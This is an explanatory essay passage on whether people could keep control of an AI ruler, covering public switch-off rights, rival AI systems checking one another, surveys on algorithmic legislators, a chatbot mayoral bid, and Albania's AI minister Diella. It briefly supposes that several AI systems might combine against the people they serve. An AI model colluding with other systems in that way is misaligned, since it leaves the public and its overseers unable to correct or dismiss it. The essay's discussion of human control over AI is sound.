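It would be dangerous to give one person the right to switch off the AI ruler, because that person could use the threat to control everyone else. The public could hold the right instead, but they would need an agreed procedure for using it. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that people keep a tyrant in power by obeying him and could bring him down by refusing to obey. Pettit calls this a fallacy because people, like would-be strikers, cannot count on one another to join in. A regular referendum would solve that problem, but voters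 might not dare to switch off a system that ran the hospitals and power stations unless something else could run them.

Several rival AI systems could provide that replacement. They could also check one another's decisions, so if one refused a baker a permit, the baker could appeal to another. Like Simpson's masters, they might combine against people, but that would require several systems to go wrong in compatible ways.

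Hamilton wants international institutions to hold AI companies to account, because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than national governments can respond. He also values small powers for users, such as the iPhone option to stop an app from tracking what they do elsewhere. Neither would be enough to control an AI ruler, and an international body strong enough to do it would raise Caplan's worry about world government.

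An AI system that voters could dismiss and judges could overrule would be more like a powerful official than a ruler. Unelected central bankers already set interest rates that affect millions of mortgages, but a parliament can change their instructions. People could hand a great deal of work to AI on similar terms without being dominated by it. They would lose some of the benefits of wise rule, because they might dismiss the system for introducing a necessary but unpopular tax. People who would rather be governed well than have that choice would probably think that loss too great.

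### What people say they want

In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some of their national legislators with an algorithm. In the European countries, 51% supported the idea, and younger people were more supportive than older ones. About two-thirds of Spaniards were in favour, while 69% of Britons were against. Three-quarters of Chinese respondents supported the idea, but 60% of Americans did not.

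Some of these people may have been expressing a low opinion of politicians, and the question was about giving an algorithm some seats, not the whole government. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge different ways of setting the European Union's budget. Respondents considered the existing process the most democratic. They rated politicians and AI deciding together about as highly as the existing process for the quality of procedures and results, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

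People who distrust the officials they deal with may prefer a machine. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser (2021) found that Black Americans tended to prefer a traffic camera to a police officer when the local force had few Black officers. None of these surveys covered an AI ruler that people could never remove, and all of them predate today's AI systems.

In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot based on ChatGPT make the decisions. He won about 3% of the vote. As Hamilton recounts, OpenAI had already cut off Miller's access to ChatGPT, so a company had intervened in the election before voters could decide.

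### Albania's AI minister

Albania is the first country to call an AI system a minister. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, put it in charge of public procurement, which is how the state chooses its suppliers. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, he promised that this would make procurement "100 percent free of corruption".

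Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* notes that observers regard the appointment as symbolic because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens. Diella's speech to parliament, reported in Semini's *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025), included the argument that the constitution does not mention "flesh or blood". But a decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, and Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* says the system was not really part of the government.

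Diella mostly helps people with paperwork. The government credits it with more than 3 million interactions and over 160,000 official documents, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The latest version lets people ask for a document in ordinary language, then finds the right service and helps them use it. This probably saves them time, but any government website could offer the same help without a minister.

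ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that Diella's role in procurement was still unclear after a year and that officials had only just drafted the technical specifications. In November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement system in which everything would pass through Diella, according to Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026). But he also said that a second AI system would help and that anyone with doubts could check the process by hand, as Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports.

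Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella and accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The people who write an AI's instructions may still be open to bribes even though the software has no use for them.

Albanians can still hold the people behind Diella to account, although the Lowy Institute cites a description of it as "avatar democracy", in which accountability becomes a performance. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha is suing the government for using her face and voice, which she says she never agreed to. There is also a case in the Constitutional Court. If voters remove Rama at the next election, his successor can switch Diella off.
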